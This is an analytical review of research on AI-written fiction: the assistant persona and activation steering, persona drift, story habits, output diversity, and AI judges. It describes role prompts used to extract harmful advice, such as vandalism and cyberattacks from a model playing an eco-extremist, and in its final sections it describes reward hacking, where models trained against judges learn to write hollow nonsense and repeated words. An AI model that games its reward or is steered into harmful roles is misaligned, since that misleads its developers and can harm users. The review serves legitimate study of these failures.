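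Characters can also influence the assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that assistants trained on short stories pick up traits from human characters who resemble them.

### The assistant axis

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have looked for the assistant persona inside the model. As a language model processes each token, it computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, recorded these while three open chat models (Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3) answered questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Each role had five different prompts and 240 questions, such as how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work. An AI judge removed answers in which the model hadn't taken on the role. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations for each role, did the same for the model's ordinary answers,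 and subtracted:

assistant axis = average for ordinary answers − average across the roles

The result is a direction in activation space, with reviewers and consultants towards the assistant's end and ghosts, bards and hermits towards the other. For Gemma and Qwen, "poet" was one of the roles least like the assistant.

Researchers can change how fully a model plays a role by adding a multiple of this direction to its activations, which is called steering. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen it was an economist and asked where it came from, it said that Alibaba had developed it. When they steered it away from the assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Steering made role-play more convincing only up to a point. When it was stronger, models often switched to another default voice and wrote mystical, theatrical prose.

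Steering Llama towards the assistant produced something much like the alleged leak. Playing an eco-extremist, Llama recommended vandalism and cyberattacks against polluting businesses. After steering, it stayed in the role but recommended boycotts and reports to regulators. Lu and colleagues wanted this result because they were testing prompts that use a role to extract harmful advice. They also tried a limit that stops activations from moving too far from the assistant's end. It cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores for following instructions, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They didn't test fiction, so the effect on a novelist's work is unknown.

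The axis partly predates post-training. Lu and colleagues took it from chat models and used it to steer the corresponding base models, which then described themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. Post-training seems to have selected and developed a type of speaker already common in human writing.

In these experiments, the models answered questions in character rather than writing stories, and the judges assessed identity and harm, not prose. The experiments show that a model can play a role while staying close to the assistant. They don't show how close an ordinary narrator is to the assistant, or whether readers would prefer a narrator further away.

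### Role-play and storytelling

The assistant's voice may leak more when a model is asked to be a character than when it is asked to write about one. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a small Gemma model using a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's activations into thousands of simpler patterns called features. Strengthening some features had recognisable effects, such as making the model offer help or comfort the user.

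The model responded to emotional messages as itself and as four characters: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog named Poppy. A feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of responses from each, including the robot. On average, features for the assistant's typical behaviour were active in 82% of ordinary responses and 57% of role-play. None was active in more than 2.2% of stories. A Llama model showed the same pattern.

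This is the best evidence against a simple leak into stories, but it doesn't rule out a subtler one. The responses were only 50 tokens long, too short for a narrator to reach the end of a story and explain its moral. A character consoling another character may also activate different features than the assistant consoling a user.

Danilov and colleagues also found features that were active in role-play and stories but rarely in ordinary answers. When they suppressed one of these features in Llama, an elven archivist sounded like a chatbot describing its services, introducing herself as "an expert in information management, classification, and retrieval". When they strengthened it, she said she was honoured to serve in the library's hallowed halls, which isn't good writing either.

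### Drift in long conversations

A model that starts in character may not stay in character. In *Persistent Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven chat models play eight fictional characters, including Michael Scott, HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, for more than 100 rounds of conversation. In each conversation, the user either interviewed the character or asked for practical help, such as a travel plan or a shortbread recipe.

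An AI judge found that the characters' style, knowledge and consistency all declined, especially when the user wanted practical help. On a personality questionnaire, the models' answers moved away from the character's traits and towards the answers the same models gave with no character assigned. The conversations fitted within the models' memory limits, so the models still had access to the instruction.

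The instruction may still have had less influence as the conversation grew. A model that gradually stops following it will return to its default, whatever that is, so this drift could happen even if the assistant persona had no special pull. Either way, a writer who makes enough requests will find that Lestat starts to sound like a helpful chatbot.

Lu and colleagues found that the direction of drift depends on the conversation. The model moved away from the assistant persona when users made emotional confessions, asked about its nature, or requested a particular authorial voice, such as a rougher and more ironic one. It stayed near the persona when users asked practical questions or requested edits. The latest message predicted the model's position much better than it predicted how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

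In one test, Qwen played a broker of inside information. Questions about the broker's background moved it further into the role, while requests for explanations moved it back toward the assistant. It consistently answered the early harmful requests but refused a later one in half of the runs. A novelist who keeps interrupting a scene to ask for edits might also weaken the characters' voices, though nobody has tested this.

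### Stories that explain themselves

The largest study of narration in AI fiction is *StoryScope* by Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026). They took 10,272 published short stories and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a prompt that could have produced each one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 then wrote stories from these prompts. Including the human originals, the collection has 61,608 stories, averaging about 4,750 words.

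GPT-5.1 compared a sample of the stories and proposed questions about how they were told. The researchers reduced these to 304 questions, and Gemini 3 Flash answered each one for every story. In a check of 240 answers, Gemini agreed with two human readers at least as well as they agreed with each other. The table gives the percentage of stories with each trait.

| Trait | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
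| Narrator comments on the theme | 52 | 77 |
| Characters debate philosophy | 34 | 59 |
| No subplots | 57 | 79 |
| Resolution through understanding or acceptance | 27 | 47 |
| Protagonist's choices are morally mixed | 59 | 38 |
| Emotion shown mainly through the body | 38 | 81 |
| Emotion mainly named outright | 29 | 8 |

Russell and colleagues chose these traits partly because the gaps were large, so the table overstates how much the stories differ in general. Still, a program using 257 questions about narrative, and none about style, distinguished human from AI stories with a score of 93.2 out of 100. Editing clichés and purple prose out of 278 Gemini stories lowered the program's score on those stories by only 1.6 points, so these habits are not just a matter of word choice.

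The first four rows fit the idea of a narrator who explains and sums up, but the last two don't. An assistant that validates feelings names them ("it's understandable that you're afraid"), yet the AI stories named emotions much less often than the human ones and described tight chests and cold sweat instead. That looks more like an exaggerated version of the workshop advice to show rather than tell. The AI narrators also addressed the reader less often, although an assistant constantly addresses its user. The row on moral choices could support either side, because a habit of balancing views should produce more morally mixed protagonists, while a habit of approving of people should produce fewer.

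The models also differed from one another. Events in Claude's stories escalated the least, and it tended to add epilogues. GPT used gossip to drive the plot in 64% of its stories, compared with 44% to 55% for the other sources. Gemini wrote the tidiest endings but also the bleakest settings, with 88% marked as bleak and oppressive. A program choosing among six possible authors from narrative alone scored 68.4, compared with 16.7 for guessing. Claude's restraint could come from a calm assistant persona, but it is hard to attribute Gemini's bleak settings to a cheerful assistant persona.

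### Other explanations for the over-explaining

Russell and colleagues' results are consistent with the assistant's voice leaking into fiction. But they compared AI stories with human ones, rather than chat models with their base models, so their results don't show that post-training caused the habits.

Length explains little of the overall difference between the human and AI stories. When the researchers compared stories of similar length, the program's score stayed at 93.2. Length could explain more of the missing subplots, since a short story has less room for them and Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi wrote about half as many words as the prompts requested. But the median request was 5,000 words, and Claude and GPT wrote slightly more than requested on average.

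The prompts are a more serious problem. Russell and colleagues told Gemini to make each prompt concise but to preserve the original story's characters, setting and "thematic direction". Telling a model that a story is about forgiveness obviously encourages it to mention forgiveness, and the human author had no such instruction. A concise prompt may also leave out the subplots. Repeating the experiment with prompts that give only a situation and two characters would show how much of the moralising remains.

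The habits could also come from pretraining. Editors had approved all the human stories, and 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* lists Joyce Carol Oates, Stephen King and Harlan Ellison among their authors. Much of the fiction that models learn from is less distinguished, and commercial genre stories often have a single plot and a clear lesson. Russell and colleagues found no significant difference in detection across six genres, which shows that the gap isn't confined to one kind of story but not where the models learned the habits.

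Li and colleagues have already collected story endings from Olmo 3 that would allow a better test. Applying Russell and colleagues' questions to those endings would show whether the base model's narrators also state the moral. If they do so as often as the chat model's narrators, the assistant persona is probably not the cause.

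## Does post-training make fiction better or worse on balance?

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) found that a base model wrote more original poems than two chat models built from it. But Shypula and colleagues (2025) found that post-training makes a model's stories more diverse when the measure of diversity takes quality into account. These findings can both be true because West and Potts looked for the most original poem in a batch, while Shypula and colleagues averaged over good and bad stories alike.

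### Original poems and pleasant poems

West and Potts tested models on tasks that reward unpredictability. In one, a model chooses a hiding place, and an opponent who knows how likely the model is to choose each place searches the most likely one. The 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 escaped 75.5% of the time, compared with 31.0% for Meta's chat version. Their poetry experiment is more relevant to fiction, because a story can be predictable and still be good, whereas a predictable player is bound to lose this game.

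West and Potts asked the base model and two models trained from it, Meta's chat version and Tülu 3, for four-line poems about coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones. For each topic, they drew five poems at random from each model and had people recruited online compare them in pairs. In separate tasks, participants chose the more original poem, the more pleasant one or the one they preferred. West and Potts used 720 comparisons in all to rank the 15 poems on each topic.

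The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics, the most pleasant poem on none, and the most preferred poem on one. Its winning coffee poem opens "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine, / Dance through my receptors within." One of the chat models wrote the most pleasant coffee poem, which opens "Rich aroma fills the air / As morning dawns, with coffee's care". Three of that model's five coffee poems share this first line, and all five of its sleep poems begin with "Softly".

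Four topics is a small sample. If the rankings were random, a model with a third of the poems would win all four originality contests only about 1% of the time, so that result is unlikely to be luck. But it would win none of the pleasantness contests about 20% of the time. The median preference rank of the base model's poems, 10.5 out of 15 where 8 is the middle, is better evidence that people liked them less.

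The set-up also helped the base model. West and Potts kept generating until each model had 20 poems of exactly four lines, so a base model that often failed to follow the request was not penalized. The poems were also too short to show whether a model would lose track of a plot. And a contest rewards a model's best poem, which matters more to an editor than to someone who reads only the first output.

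Participants' preferences were almost uncorrelated with originality (a rank correlation of −0.08) and modestly correlated with pleasantness (0.34). A reward model trained on choices like these would learn to score pleasant poems higher, but not original ones. That fits the view that preference training contributes to blandness, though the people whose choices shaped Llama may have had different tastes.

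Originality is also only part of literary quality. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) point out in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* that researchers usually define creativity as novelty plus value. They had the base and post-trained versions of two 7-billion-parameter models write very short stories, then measured how surprising each token was to an unrelated base model. Post-training made the stories 7% to 9% less surprising for OLMo 2 and about 24% to 25% less for Zephyr. They don't treat this as a loss of quality, because earlier research found that generated text gets worse when it is either very predictable or very improbable.

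### Counting every story or only the good ones

Diversity can be measured by counting the different stories among everything a model writes, or only among the stories that meet a quality threshold. These two measures can rank the same models in opposite orders.

Suppose a base model and a chat model each write ten stories, and a reader scores them from 1 to 10. These numbers are invented for illustration:

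- The base model's stories have ten different plots and score 9, 7, 5, 4, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1.
- The chat model's stories have three plots. Six are about a lighthouse keeper (7, 7, 6, 6, 6, 6), three are about a clockmaker (7, 6, 6) and one is about a baker (6).

The average score is 3.8 for the base model and 6.3 for the chat model. The table shows how many different plots remain as the reader gets stricter.

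| Minimum score | Base model's plots | Chat model's plots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (every story counts) | 10 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |

The base model is far ahead if every story counts, but the chat model leads if only stories that are at least decent count. If only excellent stories count, the base model leads again, but only because the example gives it a story rated 9. Writers who admire base models report finding passages that good, but nobody has measured how often they occur.

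The rest of the example is close to what Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*. They took ten responses to each of a set of open-ended requests, not all of them for fiction. Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter base model averaged 8.1 different answers out of ten and a reward-model score of 1.3. The chat version averaged 2.6 different answers and a score of 7.6.

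Shypula and colleagues counted a computer program only if it ran without errors. Stories have no such test, so the combined measure for stories weights the difference between two stories by the quality of both. In the invented example, each story's quality is its score divided by 10, and the difference between two stories is 0 if they share a plot and 1 if they don't. The measure then averages 0.14 for the base model's pairs and 0.24 for the chat model's. The chat model scores higher despite having only three plots because most of the base model's pairs include a poor story.

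### What the scores for individual models show

Shypula and colleagues report that post-trained models did better than base models on this measure overall, but the scores for individual models are less consistent. The table shows these scores averaged over three prompt styles and multiplied by 100.

| Base model | Base | Tülu after SFT | Tülu after DPO | Meta's chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
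| Llama 2, 7B | 4.8 | 12.3 | 13.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 2, 70B | 7.0 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 9.3 | 19.4 | 19.2 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 15.3 | 19.4 | 18.5 | 7.5 |

Every Tülu model scored higher than its base model on the diversity of acceptable stories, and every Meta chat model scored lower, so the effect of post-training depended on who did it. The two Tülu columns have the same average, so the table provides no evidence that preference training improved on SFT. That is hard to reconcile with the large advantage that Shypula and colleagues report for preference-trained models over SFT models in creative writing.

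The low scores of Meta's chat models have more than one cause. Given a plain request, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model wrote better stories than its base model (69 against 56 out of 100 for quality), but its stories were so alike that its combined score was lower. When the prompt included two example responses, the chat model's quality fell to 36, slightly below the base model's 41, perhaps because it handled the examples badly.

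The benefit of post-training also shrank as the base model improved. With a plain request, the final 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model scored 19.0 and its base model 9.9. At 70 billion parameters, the final model scored 16.0 and the base model 18.0. The larger base model wrote much better stories than the smaller one, so accounting for quality lowered its score less. If that pattern holds for today's much larger models, their base versions could do better on this measure than the older results suggest. Few outsiders can check, because companies rarely release the base versions of their best models.

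The quality weights also reflect an AI judge's taste rather than a reader's. Karouzos and colleagues avoided that problem on six tasks with checkable answers by comparing the diversity of all answers with the diversity of the correct ones. On one programming test, less than 10% of the lost diversity was among correct answers, and the rest came from making fewer mistakes. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the loss was among correct answers. They couldn't do the same for stories, which have no correct answers, so a similar comparison would first require deciding what counts as an acceptable story.

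Post-training's effect on variety also depends on whether one measures wording or meaning. Two stories by a chat model can share very few phrases and still both be about a lonely lighthouse keeper. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues' measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the reasoning version of Olmo 3, while their measure of varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Shypula and colleagues also found that post-training made the wording of stories more varied.

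### How many stories will the user read?

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, built the user's habits into their measure. They assume that after each response, the user asks for another with probability *p*, which they call patience. A response that repeats an earlier one is worth nothing. For *k* stories,

utility = (1 − p)/(1 − p^k) × the sum of p^(i−1) × u_i

where u_i is the score of the *i*th story if it is new and zero if it repeats an earlier one. The fraction at the front makes the weights add up to one. With *p* at 0, only the first story matters.

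Applied to the ten invented stories from each model, and averaged over every order in which they could appear, the formula gives:

| Patience | Stories read on average | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 2.9 |

The chat model is the better choice until the user reads an average of just under three stories, after which the base model is better. The formula favors the base model because it gives a terrible story a small positive value instead of subtracting something for the time spent reading it. A reader who counted that time as a loss would prefer the chat model up to a higher number of stories.

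A chat model is therefore the better choice for someone who wants one readable story right away. The AI judge in Karouzos and colleagues' experiment nearly always preferred the post-trained models' stories, and a base model may not write a story at all. The chat model's lack of variety doesn't matter to this reader, who will see only one story.

A writer looking for material might prefer the base model. If the invented proportions held for fifty fragments, the base model would produce five that scored 9 and 35 that scored 4 or less, while the chat model would produce nothing above 7. Some writers would willingly skim 35 bad fragments to find five good ones. Incoherence also matters less to them, because they can take one paragraph or image from a story and write the rest themselves.

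But this writer may not need a base model. Zhang and colleagues gave three chat models (Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro) 100 prompts and asked each model for eight answers per prompt, requesting a different answer each time and keeping the earlier ones in the conversation. The answers were about as varied as those of eight people who co-wrote the paper. Asking the models for unique answers without showing them the earlier ones hardly increased the variety.

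Without that help, the chat models repeated themselves heavily. In ten separate attempts at the same prompt, GPT-4o gave 2.9 different answers on average and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8. Two stories with the same plot and different character names counted as one answer. A small model, Llama 3.2 1B, gave 6.7 different answers, but many of them were poor. As a result, its utility at a patience of 0.8 was 2.8, below GPT-4o's 3.3. Among the Llama and Gemma models, the larger ones gave better first answers and lost more of their advantage as patience increased.

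*NoveltyBench* includes no base models, so it can't show what post-training changed. Creative writing is also only one of the four categories in its hand-written prompts, and the others include requests to roll an imaginary die or recommend a car. It is useful here mainly because it accounts explicitly for the user's patience. Most comparisons of AI fiction leave this out, and scoring only one story per prompt amounts to assuming that no reader would look at a second.

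### What human readers have compared

Few studies have had people read stories by both a base model and its chat version, and none seems to have appeared in 2026. Most comparisons of base and chat stories have used automatic measures or AI judges. West and Potts did ask people, but only about poems.

Wang and colleagues came closer by testing a mixture of the two kinds of model, in which a simple rule chooses between their predictions for each next word. In the best version, the base model writes words where its confidence in the next word falls below a threshold, and the chat model writes everything else, including punctuation and formatting. Raising the threshold gives the base model more of the text. The base model tends to contribute most near the beginning, where a story can still go in many directions.

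Four expert annotators compared the mixture with the chat model alone on prompts from *NoveltyBench* and from real conversations with ChatGPT:

| | Chat model | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Quality from 1 to 5, *NoveltyBench* prompts | 2.83 | 4.04 |
| Quality from 1 to 5, ChatGPT conversations | 3.44 | 3.83 |
| Judged more creative, *NoveltyBench* prompts | 20.4% | 79.6% |
| Judged more creative, ChatGPT conversations | 38.2% | 61.8% |

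A reward model had scored the chat model and the mixture about equally for quality (5.93 and 5.85), so the annotators valued something its scores didn't capture. This is encouraging evidence that a model can regain some variety and remain readable. It doesn't settle whether post-training improves fiction, because the annotators didn't rate the base model on its own and many of the prompts were unrelated to stories.

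A blind test of the base and post-trained versions of a model should report the full distribution of readers' scores, which would show how many stories from each version pass any given threshold. An average alone would hide the occasional excellent story, which is the main reason people give for tolerating a base model.

### Millions of people using the same model

A chat model can serve each user well and still make a culture's stories more alike. In the invented example, 60% of the chat model's stories are about the lighthouse keeper, 30% about the clockmaker and 10% about the baker. If millions of people each asked for one story, the chance that any two of them got the same plot would be

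0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46

Each of them would have a decent story and no reason to complain. The repetition would be obvious only to someone who read many of the stories, such as a magazine editor or contest judge. In practice, the stories should overlap less, because people ask for different things and revise what they get.

The best-known experimental support for this worry comes from a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser. According to Li and colleagues' summary, writing with AI improved individual stories but made them less diverse as a group. This early study compared writing with and without AI, so it doesn't show whether post-training was responsible.

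Shypula and colleagues report that Padmakumar and He, in a paper published the same year, found that people who wrote essays with a preference-trained model produced less varied work than people who wrote with a base model. This is better evidence that post-training itself contributes to similarity between different users' writing, though the effect may differ for stories.

Later work suggests that using several chat models adds only limited variety. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xu and others, which found that different chat models independently reuse the same narrative moves. The four models in Hamilton and Mimno's experiment likewise differed in the names they used most, but all often wrote about lighthouses. If people divided their requests among several companies' models, the resulting fiction would vary more than if everyone used one model, but less than the number of models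 would suggest.

Remedies such as asking a chat model for a different answer help a patient writer but do little to increase variety across all users. Asking again helps because the model has access to its earlier answers in that conversation, but it has no access to what it wrote for other people. If most people accept the first story, they will keep getting the same few plots, even if the model could have written many others on request.

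## What goes wrong when fiction is trained to please an AI judge?

Much of the evidence that post-training improves stories comes from AI judges, and developers use similar judges to train models. This is mostly because a story has no answer key and expert readers are slow and expensive. In one recent experiment, a model wrote 512 stories at each of 200 training steps, or 102,400 in all. A person who spent five minutes on each would need more than four years of full-time work to score them.

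Developers can replace human readers with an existing chat model that scores or compares stories, or with a reward model trained on choices people have already made. The reward model learns from human preferences, but it then has to score new stories that nobody has read. Both kinds of judge make mistakes, and the model being trained to write fiction can learn to exploit them.

### How often do judges agree with readers?

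*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of judge on stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories from a prompt and vote for the ones they like. Each of the 2,480 test pairs contained two human-written stories, one of which had clearly more votes even though it was posted later. The researchers also balanced the lengths, because the more popular story was longer in 65% of the original pairs. The table shows how often each judge picked the more popular story, where guessing would give 50%.

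| Judge | Agreement with voters (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 70 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73 |
| Best reward models trained on 43,827 other pairs | 78 |
| Reward model that reasons in writing first | 72 |

Reasoning made the trained judge worse, although it usually helps with mathematics. Fein and colleagues suggest that it adds noise to judgments about stories.

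These figures probably overstate how useful the judges would be in training, where they have to compare stories by a single AI model. For 40 prompts, the researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories each, then scored the stories with their best reward model. Forty-six people compared the highest- and lowest-scoring stories from each set. They chose the highest-scoring story 57% of the time and the lowest-scoring one 41% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices matched theirs no more often than chance. Perhaps the 64 stories were too alike for readers to have a strong preference. If not, the reward model's scores depended largely on things that readers didn't care about.

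Reddit votes also reflect a particular taste. The researchers read 50 of the pairs and found that the winners often had a surprising twist or a clever joke. A reward learned from professional editors' judgments might favour other qualities.

The chat models in the table are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may judge better. But a model that judges other text well may still judge creative writing poorly. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with human preferences on 53% of pairs from a Chinese test of cultural and creative writing. It scored 84% on RewardBench, a general test that covers chat, reasoning and safety.

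Using several AI judges doesn't necessarily help, because they can miss the same flaws. *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (2025) compared AI judges with human experts on imitations of Tang dynasty verse, which follows strict rules of form. The experts marked down Google's Gemma for breaking those rules and for occasionally slipping into English. The AI judges collectively missed the violations and rated Gemma nearly as highly as the model the experts liked best.

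### Elegant sentences and empty ones

An AI judge usually explains its score, but the explanation may not match what affected the score. Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, had DeepSeek R1 rate 30 texts ranging from Toni Morrison's *Beloved* to anonymous forum posts. In its reasoning, the model often praised the precise vocabulary of the better texts. Moëll then rewrote five famous passages by hand, weakening one feature at a time, and measured how many points out of ten each passage lost. Alibaba's QwQ model judged the same rewrites once, as a check.

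| What the rewrite weakened | Points lost, DeepSeek R1 | Points lost, QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Imagery | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Rhythm | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Author's voice | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Sentence structure | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Everything at once | 5.6 | 3.8 |

Simplifying a passage's words barely lowers its score, even though the judge praises vocabulary, so a developer who relied on the judge's comments would get a poor idea of what it was rewarding. But the rewrites weren't equally drastic. The simpler version of the opening of *Beloved* mainly changes "spiteful" to "mean" and "venom" to "anger", while the version without Morrison's voice replaces every sentence. Moëll also had no human readers rate the rewrites, so people might react the same way the judge did.

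The judge may also have scored texts higher for being famous. DeepSeek named the author or the work in its reasoning for four of the five literary texts. Moëll wrote imitations of those five authors on new subjects, and they averaged 7.8 points, compared with 9.3 for the originals. Some of that gap must be due to the imitations being worse.

A judge that gives more weight to sentence structure than to words might miss that the words make no sense. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested something close to this on OpenAI's models. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, a March 2026 AFP report in The Star, describes his method. Heilig began with three plain sentences about a man walking down a rainy street and seeing a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions, adding words from categories such as the body, film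 noir and technical jargon, and repeatedly asked the models to rate the literary quality of each version out of ten.

The most extreme versions were close to gibberish. The models gave a high rating to one that began, "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum." Heilig found that versions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 consistently preferred such nonsense, with or without reasoning enabled. Adding nonsense to an argument could also raise or lower a model's rating of it.

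AFP gives no scores or sample sizes, so the size of the effect is unclear. The plain text is also a weak comparison, since three flat sentences about a man in the rain don't deserve a high mark for literary quality. A harder test would compare the nonsense with good prose that is equally ornate but makes sense. The findings on unusual words also differ. Removing them from famous passages hardly changed the marks Moëll's judges gave, while adding some to a dull passage raised the marks from Heilig's. Both results could be right, since the studies used different models and made opposite changes, but they don't support a single account of what AI judges rate highly.

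Heilig noticed that GPT had begun to label some phrases from an earlier, published version of his test a "literary experiment". He suspected that someone at OpenAI had seen the test and modified the model to recognise them. The model could also have learned to do this from online discussion of his work. In either case, a set of nonsense sentences soon stops being a fair test once it is published.

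### Would people do any better?

Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who wasn't involved in the research, told AFP that the nonsense was a way to short-circuit an AI's judgment. But he wasn't sure that people are very different, since almost every form of intelligence has biases and blind spots.

A literary prize soon provided some support for this view. In May 2026 "The Serpent in the Grove" was named a regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. According to the New Statesman's *art against the machine* (2026), a jury chaired by the novelist Louise Doughty chose it over 7,806 other entries. The judges praised its "precise yet richly evocative" prose, but the article's writer was certain within a few sentences that GPT had written it. jamescosullivan's *AI can write prize-winning fiction. Now what?* recounts that the magazine Granta, which published the story, later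 concluded that a person had almost certainly not written it without help.

The case shows that expert readers can admire prose with a chatbot's habits, but it doesn't show that they would admire gibberish. Readers also don't always expect literature to make sense. In a Czech experiment, *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), people rated human-written modern poems as making no more sense than human-written nonsense verse. A real poem can evidently be hard to understand, so any judge will have trouble telling difficult writing from empty writing.

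Shevlin's comparison covers a single judgment, but training involves thousands. A jury that received a hundred stories with the same hollow dialogue would soon tire of it. An AI judge that scores one story at a time can't detect the repetition, so it will score the hundredth as highly as the first.

### Did AI judges make GPT-5 write this way?

In August 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 with claims about its writing, Heilig found that the model's prose sounded literary but made no sense. He proposed that OpenAI had in effect optimised GPT-5 to impress other language models rather than human readers, which led him to test GPT as a critic.

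The March 2026 tests indicate that GPT models overrate such prose. They don't show that OpenAI used judges that overrate it to train GPT-5's fiction, or that those judges caused the nonsense. OpenAI hasn't published how it trained GPT-5, so this part of the explanation remains an inference.

Heilig's worry that models pass their tastes on by judging one another is reasonable, but a model could write bad prose and rate it highly without having learned one habit from the other. If a model has come to associate literary writing with rare words and abstract nouns, it will use them when writing a literary story and look for them when scoring one. That association could come from pretraining, supervised fine-tuning examples or the tastes of human raters. The fact that the effect persists from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 would fit Heilig's worry, but it would also fit several related models inheriting the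 same data.

Sampling may contribute too. In a post on OpenAI's forum titled *GPT-5 has a temperature issue*, a user blamed a high temperature for the "light nonsense" in stories by the reasoning version of GPT-5. The non-reasoning chat version at a temperature of 0 mostly avoided it, but because both the model and the temperature had changed, it's unclear which one mattered. Random sampling also wouldn't explain why a critic rates nonsense highly, since it should make the critic's scores less consistent rather than higher.

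Another possible cause is RLVR, which is used to train models to reason and might teach them a compressed, jargon-filled style. Karouzos and colleagues' experiment with Olmo 3 offers some evidence against this, since RLVR alone hardly changed an AI judge's ratings of the model's stories. But if the judge rates nonsense highly, its ratings might not have fallen even if the stories had stopped making sense.

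To settle whether the judges cause the nonsense, researchers could train copies of one model with different judges, including one chosen for its ability to reject Heilig's sentences. If only the copies trained with judges that accept such sentences wrote nonsense, the judges would be the cause. OpenAI could run this test on its own models, and other researchers could run it on open ones.

### How training finds a judge's mistakes

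A judge can be right almost all the time and still ruin a model, because training teaches the model to write more of whatever the judge overrates. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 stories a model writes are equally good, and the judge gives them the same reward. The other story is hollow but sounds profound, and the judge gives it 1 point more. This judge would look nearly perfect on a random sample of stories.

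In the ideal solution to the training problem, the odds of the hollow kind of story grow by a factor of exp(1/β). With β, the price of drifting from the original model, at 0.1, the new odds are

(1/999) × e^10 ≈ 22

The trained model would write the hollow kind about 96% of the time. Real training usually stops well short of the ideal solution, but it moves in that direction.

Jia and colleagues at Alibaba saw something similar when they trained a base model, Qwen3-32B, to write without any supervised fine-tuning. Their requests were mostly in Chinese and included essays and workplace copy as well as fiction. In the simpler version of the experiment, a reward model trained on about 200,000 human preferences gave each response a single score. The responses grew long, and the model began to add explanations of how well it had met the user's request. Some responses became gibberish.

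The Writing-Zero method uses a judge trained to compare two responses side by side. The judge writes criteria suited to the request, criticises both responses and scores each from 0 to 10. During training, the model writes a group of responses to the same request, and the program picks one at random as the standard. Every response that beats it earns +1 and the others earn −1, so the standard rises as the model improves. If the results are too lopsided, for example 13 wins out of 16, the program discards the group, in case the standard was unusually good or bad or had some superficial feature that misled the judge.

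| Model | WritingBench | Developers' own test | Length of response | Length of self-explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.89 | 1.23 | – | – |
| Trained with the simple reward model | 8.87 | 2.83 | 1,872 | 417 |
| Writing-Zero | 8.29 | 3.84 | 1,292 | 58 |
| Separate model with SFT | 8.56 | 3.31 | 1,251 | 125 |

Explanation took up 22% of the average response from the model trained with the simple reward model and 4% of Writing-Zero's, though the paper doesn't say whether it measured length in words, characters or tokens. The model that had sometimes written gibberish also got the highest score in the table on WritingBench, a public benchmark with automated scoring. But it ranked last of the three trained models on the developers' own test, which was scored by another reward model that they say agrees closely with human ratings.

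The simple reward model was the more accurate judge, agreeing with human preferences on 65% of the creative-writing pairs, compared with 58% for the judge that trained Writing-Zero. As in the invented example, average accuracy was a poor guide to the results of training. But Jia and colleagues changed both the judge and the training method, so we can't tell from their experiment how much each contributed.

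The Writing-Zero paper also doesn't report human ratings of the Writing-Zero model itself. Human evaluators instead judged Writing-R1, a version trained from a model that had already been through SFT. It clearly improved on that starting model, winning on 47 of 166 requests, losing on 13 and tying on the rest. Against a version trained from the same starting point with the simple reward model, it won 28, lost 18 and tied 120, a difference that could easily be chance. SFT may have prevented the worst failures in the version trained with the simple reward model, in which case the new method matters most for models trained without SFT.

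### Penalties that change during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, studied short stories more directly. They trained a post-trained Qwen model further, using the prompts and the best reward model from *LitBench*. The reward model's preferences therefore came from Reddit voters rather than from another AI model. During training, the reward model's scores kept rising, but the stories' scores on a separate benchmark rose and then fell. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The share of the model's private reasoning that named the r/WritingPrompts forum rose from 1% to 59%.

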